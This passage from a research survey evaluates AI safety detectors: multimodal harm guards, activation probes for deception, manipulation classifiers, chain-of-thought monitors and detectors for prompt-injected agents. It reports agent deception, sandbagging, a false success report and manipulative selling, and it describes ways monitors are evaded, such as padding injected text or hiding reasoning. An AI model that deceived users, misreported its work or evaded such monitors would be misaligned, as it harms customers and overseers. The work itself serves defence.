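Even this benefit arose mostly because the evaluation gave ECSO's later steps the plain request instead of the disguised one that the attacker sent. When ECSO got only the disguised version, the mountain image reduced harmful answers by 3 points instead of 63, and by 11 points in a repeat, neither of which was statistically significant. Three of seven combinations of model and attack still showed a significant reduction, of 15 to 27 points. In a separate test on two open models, giving the plain request to the step that judges harm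 made no significant difference, but giving it to the step that writes the new answer did for the code attacks. The apparent improvement therefore did not come from better detection.

The blank-image control should include harmless prompts too. With no defence, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 20% of harmless text prompts, 62% with the blank image attached and 79% with the mountain sentence attached. Without this control, an evaluator could blame a detector for false alarms that any attached picture would have caused.

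### Harm in the combination

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the message "I want to fly" with a photo of a person standing on a rooftop. The text and the photo are each harmless, but together they may express suicidal intent.

Suppose an operator runs one detector on the text and another on the image, and flags the pair if either detector flags its part. The text detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, and the image detector wrongly flags 3% of harmless images. If their errors are independent, they flag 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.9% of dangerous pairs made from harmless parts. They also flag 4.9% of harmless pairs made from similar parts, so they do no better than chance at distinguishing the two, even if both detectors have 100% recall on content that is harmful by itself.

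Adding the two scores instead of checking them separately can help in some cases, but not in general. Imagine a pet-care assistant that should flag bad advice. The text is either "Give the dog this" or "Never give the dog this", and the picture shows either chocolate or water. Giving chocolate and withholding water are bad advice, and the other two pairs are fine. Let a and b be the scores of the two texts, c and d the scores of chocolate and water, and T the threshold. To get all four pairs right, a detector that adds the scores would need

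a + c > T and b + d > T, but a + d ≤ T and b + c ≤ T

Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + c + d > 2T, but adding the last two gives a + b + c + d ≤ 2T. No scores can satisfy both, so the detector has to process the text and the image together, however well it analyzes each one separately.

A model that does process them together may still barely distinguish dangerous pairs from harmless ones. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, paired the question "How can I make the item in the image?" with pictures of safe objects, such as chairs, and dangerous ones, such as explosives. They measured how far apart the two groups were in the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B at the end of the prompt, using the Fisher discriminant ratio:

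FDR = (μ_s − μ_u)ᵀ (Σ_s + Σ_u)⁻¹ (μ_s − μ_u)

Here μ_s and μ_u are the average activations for safe and unsafe pairs, and Σ_s and Σ_u measure the spread within each group. For a single activation, the ratio is the squared distance between the averages divided by the sum of the variances. The published version adds a small constant to keep the calculation stable. The ratio was low across the model's layers. Adding a short description of the image to the question raised it, and removing the image while keeping the description lowered it again, as we would expect if captions lose information.

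A probe on these activations would have had relatively little signal to use. The safe and dangerous pictures also came from different datasets, so even the small separation may partly reflect differences between the datasets. But LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and newer ones may separate such pairs much better.

### OmniGuard: text, images, video and audio

Zhu and colleagues built OmniGuard from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts text, images, video and audio. They collected more than 210,000 labelled examples, including image–text pairs. Other models wrote an explanation for each label, and OmniGuard learned to produce the verdict, the category of harm and an explanation. The table gives F1 scores, averaged where there are several test sets:

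| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untuned | OmniGuard-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (5 sets) | 66.6 | 77.2 | 69.9 |
| Images (3 sets) | 56.3 | about 75 | 66.3 |
| Video (2 sets) | 66.5 | 81.4 | 67.1 |
| Synthesised speech (WildGuard-TTS) | 78.8 | 87.8 | 81.6 |
| Speech labelled for toxicity (MuTox) | 30.8 | 43.7 | 38.7 |

Alibaba's much larger Qwen3 models, with 235 billion parameters, matched OmniGuard on text and images but averaged 72.7 on video. The video results need some caution because the smaller OmniGuard's published scores on one of the two sets cannot both be right. They are an F1 of 92.3 and an accuracy of 82.0%, but with 18% errors, F1 cannot exceed 2 × 82 / (2 × 82 + 18) = 90.1%.

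Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0 on all three image sets because it labelled every picture safe. It received the images, unlike the text guards in the previous experiment, so its zero is a measured score rather than an undefined entry. Its accuracy still averaged 64% because most of the pictures were safe. Meta designed the guard for conversations about images, so pictures without a conversation are outside its intended task.

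The two audio scores differ by 44 points. WildGuard-TTS consists of written prompts read aloud by a speech synthesiser, and Kang and colleagues argue that converting text prompts in this way adds hardly any of the difficulties specific to audio. MuTox may be harder, but toxic clips are also a smaller share of it, which tends to lower F1. The published scores allow a rough estimate of recall. If E is the share of clips that a detector gets wrong, the share that it correctly flags is

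true positives = F1·E / (2·(1 − F1))

For OmniGuard-7B, this is 0.437 × 24.6% / (2 × 0.563), or about 9.5% of all clips. The same calculation for the other models limits the share of toxic clips to between 16% and 34%. OmniGuard's recall on MuTox is therefore between 28% and 60%, well below what the 87.8 on synthesised speech might suggest. Zhu and colleagues described audio guardrails as largely unexplored, and two English test sets are weak evidence of how a guard would perform on real calls.

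They also tested transfer between modalities by leaving one out of the safety training:

| Modality tested | F1, included in training | F1, left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The losses are small, but the omitted modality was not completely new to the model. Qwen2.5-Omni had learned to process all four modalities before safety training began, just as a multilingual model already knows languages that its detector never trained on. Video frames also resemble images, and the synthesised speech has the same kind of content as the written prompts. Leaving out text made results on the synthesised speech worse, so the written examples had been helping with the spoken ones. A guard built on a model that cannot process audio would not benefit from this kind of transfer.

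Transfer to combinations of modalities was less reliable. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version on labels without explanations. It improved on the untuned model in all four single modalities, but its accuracy fell on video–text and audio–text pairs. The version trained with explanations improved on every type of pair. However, the paper reports only accuracy for the pairs, as it does for benchmarks made up entirely of unsafe examples, so part of the gain could come from flagging more inputs, safe and unsafe alike.

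### ProGuard: equal amounts of text and images

Developers of multimodal guards usually have far more labelled text than labelled images. To counter this, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, trained a guard on about 29,000 text examples, 30,000 image–text pairs and 28,000 images. ProGuard is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct verdicts and categories. These are F1 scores for classifying prompts and images:

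| Guard or judge | Text (7 sets) | Image–text pairs | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard-7B | 90.0 | 88.4 | 74.3 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 89.8 | 80.5 | 70.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 85.4 | 44.5 | 55.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision 11B | 85.7 | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |

ProGuard scores about 16 points lower on images than on text, but so do Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, so the image set may be harder. Llama Guard 4 scores 30 points lower on images, which is better evidence of a weakness there. ProGuard's scores shouldn't be compared with OmniGuard's, because the two papers seem to calculate F1 differently. Llama Guard 3's F1 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, is 37.7 in one paper and 91.6 in the other.

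ProGuard's F1 of 88.4 on image–text pairs is less impressive than it looks, because the test pairs come from BeaverTails-V, which also supplied all of the unsafe image–text pairs in its training data. The safe training pairs came from a different dataset, so ProGuard could have learned to recognise BeaverTails-V, just as Fomin's probes could learn to recognise sources of text. Yu and colleagues note that every query in BeaverTails-V is unsafe. If that includes the test queries, there are no false positives to count, so an F1 of 88.4 corresponds to a recall of 79%, and Llama Guard 4's 44.5 to 29%. ProGuard also led at judging the answers to these queries, with 83.1 against 77.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the dataset contains both safe and unsafe answers, a guard could not do this well just by recognising the dataset.

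Familiar data had a larger effect on how well ProGuard categorized harm. It named the right category for 76.0% of unsafe images under its own scheme, compared with 30.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the categories of LlavaGuard, another image guard, ProGuard got 29.9% right and Gemini got 48.5%.

Yu and colleagues also wanted a guard that could recognise new kinds of risk. To test this, they removed half the categories from the list in the guard's instructions, showed it unsafe content, and asked whether the content fitted any remaining category. ProGuard-7B's F1 was between 57 and 68 on the seven test sets, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 15 and 43 and often assigned the content to a category that didn't fit.

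This skill is useful for keeping a list of harms up to date, but it is not the same as recall on unfamiliar harms. The guard did not have to decide whether the content was unsafe, and its training data included examples of the harms missing from the list. A test of recall on a new harm would need to leave that category out of the training data and then mix examples of it with harmless ones.

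## Do detectors recognise deception or manipulation that is reasoned in an unfamiliar way?

A type of harm can be familiar to a detector while the reasoning behind it is new. Suppose a developer trains a detector on lies told by an estate agent's chatbot. In the training examples, the chatbot's instructions tell it to lie, and when a buyer asks about damp it answers, "The flat is completely dry." After training, the detector might meet the same deception in other forms:

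- The chatbot says, "There's no damp here whatsoever." Only the wording has changed.
- Nobody has told the chatbot to lie, but it has a sales target and says the flat is dry in order to meet it. The motive is new, even if the words are the same as before.
- The chatbot answers, "The last tenants stayed for six years." This is true, but the chatbot says it to stop the buyer worrying about damp. The way of misleading is new.

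A detector that reads only the answer can't determine whether "The flat is completely dry" is a lie, because an honest chatbot would say the same about a dry flat. This is one reason researchers train probes to detect deception from a model's activations, which might show that the model has information contradicting its answer.

### How developers train a deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a widely reused method in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe it as follows:

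1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of blue whales.
2. Give it to the model twice as if it were the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the remaining words don't show whether the statement is true.
4. Record the activations at one layer of the model for each remaining token.
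5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these activations which instruction the model received.
6. To score a new answer, combine the results for its tokens, for example by averaging.

Both versions contain the same answer, so the probe cannot tell them apart by the answer's wording. It has to use the instruction's effect on the model's activations, which researchers hope reflects an intention to deceive. But the instruction and any such intention always occur together in the training data, so the probe could be detecting either one.

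A simpler type of probe makes the problem easy to calculate. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, call it the mass-mean probe. Its direction is the difference between the average activations of the deceptive and honest examples:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation x is θ·x. Suppose an instruction to deceive shifts the activations by 3 units in one direction, and preparing to mislead someone shifts them by 1 unit at right angles to it. Every deceptive training example has both shifts, so θ = (3, 1) and these examples score 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 points above the honest ones. With a threshold halfway between, at 5, the probe classifies all its training data correctly. But it misses a lie the model was not told to tell, which scores only 1, and flags a truthful answer from a model instructed to deceive, which scores 9.

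*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes can flag a model's correct answers as deceptive. Kumar told models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer anyway. Kumar checked these cases separately in two model sizes, and the probes distinguished them from honest answers as well as they distinguished real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. An operator could use such a probe to detect that a model is working under instructions to lie, but not to determine whether it has lied.

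The results for lies without an instruction are better than the made-up numbers suggest. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones in Llama-3.1-70B. To get spontaneous lies, he gave the model a scenario with a reason to deceive and no instruction to do so. These are the AUROCs for separating deceptive answers from honest ones:

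| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The probe trained on instructed lies loses some accuracy on spontaneous ones but still does far better than chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception loses almost no accuracy on instructed lies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious ones. The 0.918 may be slightly too high because it uses the token positions that worked best for this transfer. It also depends on GPT-4.1 Mini's labels for which spontaneous answers were deceptive. In a check of 120 responses, those labels matched a human's 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission.

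A probe that Luikham trained to distinguish invented facts, omissions and honest answers did not carry over from instructed examples to spontaneous deception. It correctly labelled only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer, even a probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604, so it could not have given much warning.

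### From one kind of deception to another

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using ten datasets. Some came from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and deceptive model answers in six scenarios. The probe's average AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, but only 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. Probes trained on the dataset they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

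An AUROC of 0.374 means the probe usually scores honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even if that requires leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues think the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. Changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking, and reversing the score would ruin the probe's results on the lying game.

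They also tried replacing the general instructions in step 2 with ones that describe a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Using the best replacement for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but they needed the test labels to choose it. The single replacement that did best on a small validation sample averaged 0.721. In a separate test on 16 artificial datasets, each with a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one on 12. An operator who knows which kind of deception to expect can therefore often choose a better probe, but this helps less against kinds nobody has thought of.

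Kumar found similar failures when probes trained on one kind of deception were tested on another. The three kinds were false answers given on instruction, lies in role-play and the MASK contradictions. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.982 on their own kind, but only 0.147 to 0.874 on the others. Kumar's summary gives an average transfer AUROC of 0.602 for the largest model, but the individual results in the same paper average 0.418. The exact size of the loss is therefore uncertain, though both averages are far below the in-domain results.

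### When the information is present but the probe uses the wrong direction

A probe might fail on a new kind of deception because the activations don't contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this explanation. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers in role-play scenarios that gave it an opportunity to lie. Then they applied the probe to three other datasets:

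- In "Insider Trading Confirm", a simulated trader who has already hidden its use of inside information must say whether it used any. The AUROC was 0.874.
- In "Insider Trading Report", the trader decides whether to admit the same thing in a report. The AUROC was 0.706.
- In "Sandbagging", the model follows instructions to do badly on some tasks on purpose. The AUROC was 0.606.

Next, they used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions in which the role-play activations vary most. They kept only each activation's position along these directions and trained new probes on labelled examples from each of the three datasets. The new probes had AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on Sandbagging. The 100 numbers therefore contained enough information to separate the honest answers from the deceptive ones, and the role-play probe had failed because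 it combined them wrongly.

A probe trained only on role-play data can also do well on other kinds of deception if it uses the right directions. Yoo and Skapars searched for a small subset of the 100 directions, and with 13 to 15 of them the probe's AUROC rose to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging. But the search used labelled examples from those datasets to choose the directions, and a detector's developer has no such examples for an unfamiliar kind of deception.

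To choose directions without labels, the researchers had GPT-5-mini describe each one from the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on it, then rate how useful it was likely to be for detecting deception elsewhere. A probe using the 19 best-rated directions had an AUROC of 0.881 on Insider Trading Report and 0.662 on Sandbagging. It achieved 78% of the labelled search's improvement on Insider Trading Report and 25% on Sandbagging. The method is promising, but an operator without labels would not know which result to expect.

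The experiment also doesn't show that the 100 directions contain a general signal of deception. A probe trained on the Sandbagging data may use anything that separates the two classes, including shortcuts of the kind Fomin found in attack datasets. The test was also easier than real monitoring, where a probe would have to score ambiguous answers. Yoo and Skapars removed the 218 of 473 insider-trading reports and 379 of 1,000 sandbagging answers that GPT-4o had labelled ambiguous.

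### How many lies would a probe catch?

Bajwa and Poesio report recall as well as AUROC for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Besides deception, they trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, where a mistake could do serious harm, and sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false claim. For each behaviour they built five probes, which differ in how they calculate the direction and combine the tokens. The table gives the range over the five, with recall measured at a false positive rate of 1%:

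| Behaviour | AUROC, in-domain | Recall, in-domain | AUROC, new data | Recall, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.948–1.000 | not reported | 0.571–0.722 | 1.8–7.5% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.885–0.996 | 30.6–94.4% | 0.686–0.774 | 2.3–7.3% |
| Sycophancy | 0.928–0.976 | 60.2–86.5% | 0.802–0.879 | 1.8–20.0% |

On new data, the deception probes catch only slightly more than the 1% of lies that flagging 1% of all answers at random would catch. The deception probes' in-domain recall is missing because the test set had fewer than 100 honest examples, too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%. For the other two behaviours, recall falls much more steeply than the AUROC. The sycophancy probe that performs best on new data still has an AUROC of 0.879 there, but its recall drops from 86.2% to 20.0%. The new sycophancy data uses the same conversational template and only replaces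 claims about cities, companies and translations with arithmetic.

The deception figures on new data combine two very different datasets. The AUROC was between 0.818 and 0.992 on the 54 examples of AI Liar, and between 0.554 and 0.706 on the 742 examples of Roleplaying. In AI Liar, a sales assistant says that a T-shirt contains no cotton, which is honest or deceptive depending on how the system message describes the shirt. The probes' training data has the same structure, with identical answers in different contexts.

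In Roleplaying, the context is the same for the honest and deceptive answers. For example, a student who has missed a deadline through poor time management either admits it or invents a grandmother's operation. A probe that responded only to the context would give the two answers similar scores. Bajwa and Poesio's results suggest that their probes can detect deception with an unfamiliar motive if the context still separates honest examples from deceptive ones, but do much worse when only the answer separates them.

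Model size may also matter. The Apollo Research probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and Bajwa and Poesio think larger models may represent deception more clearly. But in Kumar's tests, transfer between kinds of deception did not improve consistently as the models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

### Style is easier to repair than the kind of deception

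Kumar also tested whether probes still work when a model lies in an unfamiliar style, by telling Gemma models to answer like a pirate, for example, or sarcastically. The AUROC of a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485 over eight styles, which is about chance. Much of this drop came from the choice of layer, since a probe at another layer of the same model averaged about 0.92 on the same styles without any special training.

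Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data raised the second probe's average on the other four, which it had not been trained on, from 0.921 to 0.983. Sarcasm was the hardest, at 0.932. The deceptive examples still came from instructions to lie, so the probe could have become better at recognising those instructions in any style rather than at recognising lying.

### Manipulation with an unfamiliar argument

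A manipulation detector may have no access to the model's activations. A consumer-protection agency, for example, might see only the conversation between a customer and a company's assistant. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. In one of its scenarios, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without further instructions, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline told it in a hidden system message to promote the voucher, the assistant gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

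The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and trained text classifiers on some of them. One task was to tell whether a reply that pushes the company's option exploits something the customer has disclosed, which could be distress, money trouble, a lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. Assistants used a different type of argument for each. They mostly promised distressed customers emotional relief, and they told customers with money trouble that the cost was really a saving or an investment.

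Classifiers trained on three of the four vulnerabilities had an AUROC of 0.730 on the fourth, whose argument was new to them, compared with 0.840 for classifiers trained on the same number of replies covering all four. When another model paraphrased the replies, the AUROC fell by only 0.013, or by 0.032 if the paraphrase also had to avoid telltale phrases such as "since you". The unfamiliar argument apparently lowered the AUROC more than unfamiliar wording did. But a new vulnerability also changes the customer's message, and rephrasing the disclosures alone lowered the AUROC by 0.062, so the argument may explain only part of the 0.11 loss.

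Even on familiar vulnerabilities, the better of the two classifiers missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative replies that open models gave to vulnerable customers. In the control conversations, where customers said the opposite (that money was no problem, for example), it missed 8% to 16%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sympathetic and exploitative replies share many words because both mention the customer's worry.

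### Manipulation with a hidden goal

The other main task was to tell whether a push came from a goal set by the company or arose without one. The companies' instructions either stated the goal openly to the assistant or told it to hide the goal by writing in a certain style, like a neutral adviser, a caring friend or someone who gives only plain facts. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of training and test style:

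| Trained on | Open goal | Neutral adviser | Caring friend | Plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open goal | 0.938 | 0.592 | 0.883 | 0.480 |
| Neutral adviser | 0.579 | 0.953 | 0.942 | 0.928 |
| Caring friend | 0.729 | 0.805 | 0.995 | 0.593 |
| Plain facts | 0.459 | 0.798 | 0.532 | 0.996 |

A detector trained on open goals detects most pushes from a "caring friend" but does no better than chance on plain facts. Training on the neutral-adviser replies works well on all three hidden styles, and one classifier trained on the full set of these replies reached 0.955 on the neutral-adviser style. But a detector trained this way is close to chance on open goals, so neither training set covers both open goals and all three hidden styles.

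The high scores on the diagonal may come largely from recognising a writing style. The comparison replies came from assistants with no goal and no instruction about style. A detector trained on plain facts could therefore succeed by flagging dry, factual replies, which would explain why it scores 0.996 on its own style and 0.459 on open goals. It might then also flag replies from an honest company's assistant that had been asked to stick to the facts. Testing the detector on replies written under the same style instruction, but without a goal, would show how often this happens.

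Two human annotators also found hidden goals hard to recognise. On 50 pushes that mixed neutral-adviser replies with replies from assistants without a goal, they were right 56% and 66% of the time, and the detector trained on open goals 58%. On 50 pushes where the goals were open, the annotators were right 64% and 80% of the time, and the detector 88%.

These styles had much less effect on detecting the exploitation itself, where classifiers trained on open goals had an AUROC of 0.865 on the caring-friend replies and 0.906 on plain facts. An agency could therefore often identify a reply that exploits a customer's money trouble, even if it could not show from the conversation that the company had asked for it.

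### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read these steps and flag signs of deception, as AlignmentCheck does when it looks for an agent that has abandoned the user's task. Such a monitor may handle unfamiliar arguments better than a probe does. If the estate agent's chatbot writes, "Mentioning the damp would cost me the sale, so I'll talk about the tenants," the monitor doesn't need to have seen this trick before to flag it.

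However, the monitor depends on the model writing its plan down. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's written steps did not match how it reached its answer, and warn that a model can reason without showing it while producing an innocent-looking chain of thought.

As with captions and transcripts, recall depends on how often the evidence reaches the detector. Suppose the written reasoning reveals the deception in 60% of deceptive answers, and the monitor flags 95% of those and 2% of the other deceptive answers. It catches 58% of deceptive answers overall. If a new version of the model reveals the deception in only 30% of them, the same monitor catches 30%. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was less monitorable than before. An operator who changes the model therefore needs to measure the monitor's recall again, even if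 the monitor stays the same.

A detector for agents can also compare what the agent reports with what it did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to forward an email with a return label to a friend. The attachment was unreadable, so the agent wrote a text file, sent it under the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. Its final message looks like any other report of success. The researchers' auditor, a prompted language model, checks such claims against the record of the agent's actions and the tools' responses, so it can find a false report whatever reasoning led to it. It could catch the chatbot's lie about damp if the chatbot had opened a survey of the flat, but not if the record contained nothing about the flat's condition.

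## What happens when the domain, the tools or the deployment change?

A detector that reads the record of an agent's actions may stop working when the agent gets new tools. Suppose a travel company trains a detector on sessions in which its assistant can search for flights and send email. In these sessions, a hijacked assistant sends more emails than usual, and the detector learns to flag the increase. The company then adds a payments tool. If the assistant makes ten calls in a session and four go to the new tool, only 60% of the calls use tools that appeared in the detector's training data.

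Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki call this share the tool coverage in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*:

tool coverage = test calls to tools that appear in the harmless training sessions / all test calls

They measured how detectors perform against indirect injections as it falls. The detector scores the record of each session after it ends and alerts an analyst, so it can find hijacked sessions but can't stop them.

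Most of the experiments use AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions generated by a Llama model. Its five domains are email, banking, web, coding and medicine, and no two domains share any of its 103 tools. The agent is hijacked in 5,536 sessions. The others are ordinary sessions, hard negatives and failed attacks. Abbasi and colleagues compared these detectors:

- The behavioural model is a logistic regression on ten features that don't name any tool, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs.
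- The combined model adds the number of calls to each known tool.
- The sequence model is a small recurrent network that reads the tools in order, together with the same ten features.
- The embedding model uses a pretrained encoder to turn the text of each step into a vector.
- The word model is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the whole record, including the attacker's text.
- AlignmentCheck, Meta's prompted monitor, receives the tools' names and arguments but not their outputs. Nobody trained it on either benchmark in the study.

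### Hiding the tool names

When all the tools were familiar, the sequence model ranked sessions best of the first three detectors and the behavioural model worst. Abbasi and colleagues then hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the test sessions, so that the detectors treated them as unknown. Nothing else about the sessions changed. The false positive rates in the table are for a threshold that catches 80% of the training attacks:

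| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positives, all known | False positives, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |
| Sequence, trained with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The order of the first three reversed as coverage fell. The combined model's AUROC dropped to 0.853 at 78% coverage, 0.825 at 48% and 0.800 at 23%. At 48% it was no better than the behavioural model, and the sequence model had also lost its lead over the combined one. An operator whose agent makes half its calls to new tools therefore gains nothing from the more complex detectors, and one whose agent uses mostly new tools would do better with the simplest detector.

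New tasks had no measurable effect as long as the tools stayed the same, and neither did new names, companies and dates. Abbasi and colleagues contrast this with MCPShield, an earlier study in which the AUROC of detection based on tool names fell from 0.898 to 0.640 on new tasks. In AgentDrift, all the tasks in a domain use the same tools, so testing on new tasks in that domain introduces no new tools.

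Leaving a whole domain out of training removes all its tools as well. The table gives the AUROC on each domain when the training data included it, followed by the AUROC when it didn't:

| Domain | Behavioural | Combined | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.793 → 0.808 | 0.786 → 0.745 | 0.916 → 0.639 |
| Banking | 0.832 → 0.854 | 0.853 → 0.828 | 0.915 → 0.736 |
| Web | 0.886 → 0.896 | 0.927 → 0.862 | 0.925 → 0.726 |
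| Email | 0.804 → 0.792 | 0.894 → 0.739 | 0.966 → 0.671 |
| Coding | 0.845 → 0.852 | 0.894 → 0.814 | 0.944 → 0.695 |

In every held-out domain, the behavioural model performs best and the sequence model worst. This is an extreme case, because real companies' tools usually overlap more than AgentDrift's do. When Abbasi and colleagues ran a similar test on recorded sessions from the agent benchmark AgentDojo, the combined model did not consistently score below the behavioural one. The reversal is therefore worth checking for when an agent gets new tools, but it won't happen every time.

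### Why unknown tools distort the score

The combined model adds up two groups of features:

score = w_A·z_A + w_B·z_B + b

Here z_A contains the tool counts, z_B the behavioural features, w_A and w_B their learned weights, and b a constant. Before the calculation, the software standardises each feature by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a session uses no known tool, all its counts are zero, and standardisation turns them into the same list of numbers, c, every time. The score becomes

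score = w_B·z_B + (w_A·c + b)

The part in brackets is the same for all such sessions, so it can't change their ranking, but it can push them over the threshold. In the five held-out domains, w_A·c raised the score by 1.65 to 1.90. The score is the logarithm of the estimated odds of an attack, so this multiplied those odds by five to seven for both harmless and hijacked sessions.

The order now depends only on the behavioural weights, which the model learned together with the tool weights. For example, if the number of calls to an email tool is enough to detect most attacks, the model may give little weight to the share of calls that send or delete something. That weight is too small when the tool count is missing. The behavioural model was trained without tool counts, so its weights work better here.

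The sequence model represents all unknown tools with a single symbol that never occurs in its training data, so it never learns a useful value for that symbol. As a result, harmless sessions in the held-out domains scored an average of 6.5 higher than harmless training sessions, compared with 0.5 higher when the tools were known.

Abbasi and colleagues used dropout to prepare the sequence model for missing tools, replacing each tool in its training data with the unknown symbol 20% of the time. This raised the model's AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794 when no tools were known, without lowering it when the tools were known. For the combined model, they added a copy of the training data without tool counts. The model then ranked the held-out sessions almost exactly as the behavioural model did.

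Dropout gives a detector no information about what a new tool does. Even with dropout, the sequence model had a lower AUROC than the behavioural model in all five held-out domains. For an agent with entirely new tools, dropout mainly prevents the detector from doing worse than a simpler one.

### Thresholds and a clue the attacker controls

A detector can keep ranking sessions well in a new domain and still need a new threshold. The embedding model's encoder can process any tool name as text, so the model has no special symbol for unknown tools. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every held-out domain. But at the threshold from training, its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in medicine, coding and web, and its recall fell to 62.0% in email and 34.5% in banking.

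Abbasi and colleagues also reset each detector's threshold using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain, so that it raised as many alerts as before. This reduced the combined model's false alarms. But if only 2% of the new sessions were attacks, the sequence model's recall would drop to between 12% and 27%. An operator who resets thresholds this way can control the number of alerts without knowing how many attacks the detector now misses.

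The behavioural model's stable results rely largely on the length of the tools' outputs, which makes them less reassuring. In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions tend to have shorter outputs, probably because of how the benchmark was generated. Without its two length features, the model's AUROC fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in every held-out domain. In AgentDojo, by contrast, hijacked sessions have slightly longer outputs.

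An attacker can easily change this length, since the planted text is part of a tool's output. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text in each hijacked test session reduced recall from 77.1% to 3.3% for the combined model, from 68.2% to zero for the sequence model and from 79.6% to 53.1% for the embedding model. The researchers did not test whether an agent would still obey the longer text, and no attacker in the study adapted to the detectors in any other way.

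### From synthetic sessions to recorded ones

To test transfer to another benchmark, Abbasi and colleagues used recorded AgentDojo sessions from five models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attack succeeded in 2,294 sessions, and another 392 were harmless. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage was 7.5%. These are the AUROCs on AgentDojo:

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
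|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 (no training) | – |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 (no training) | – |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift performs at chance on AgentDojo. At its training threshold, the combined model flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

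The right-hand column is a within-target control. An AUROC near 0.5 can mean that a detector learned something that doesn't apply to the new benchmark, or that its inputs contain little useful information there. Training the same design on the new benchmark helps distinguish these explanations. The researchers did this with AgentDojo, always testing on user tasks excluded from training.

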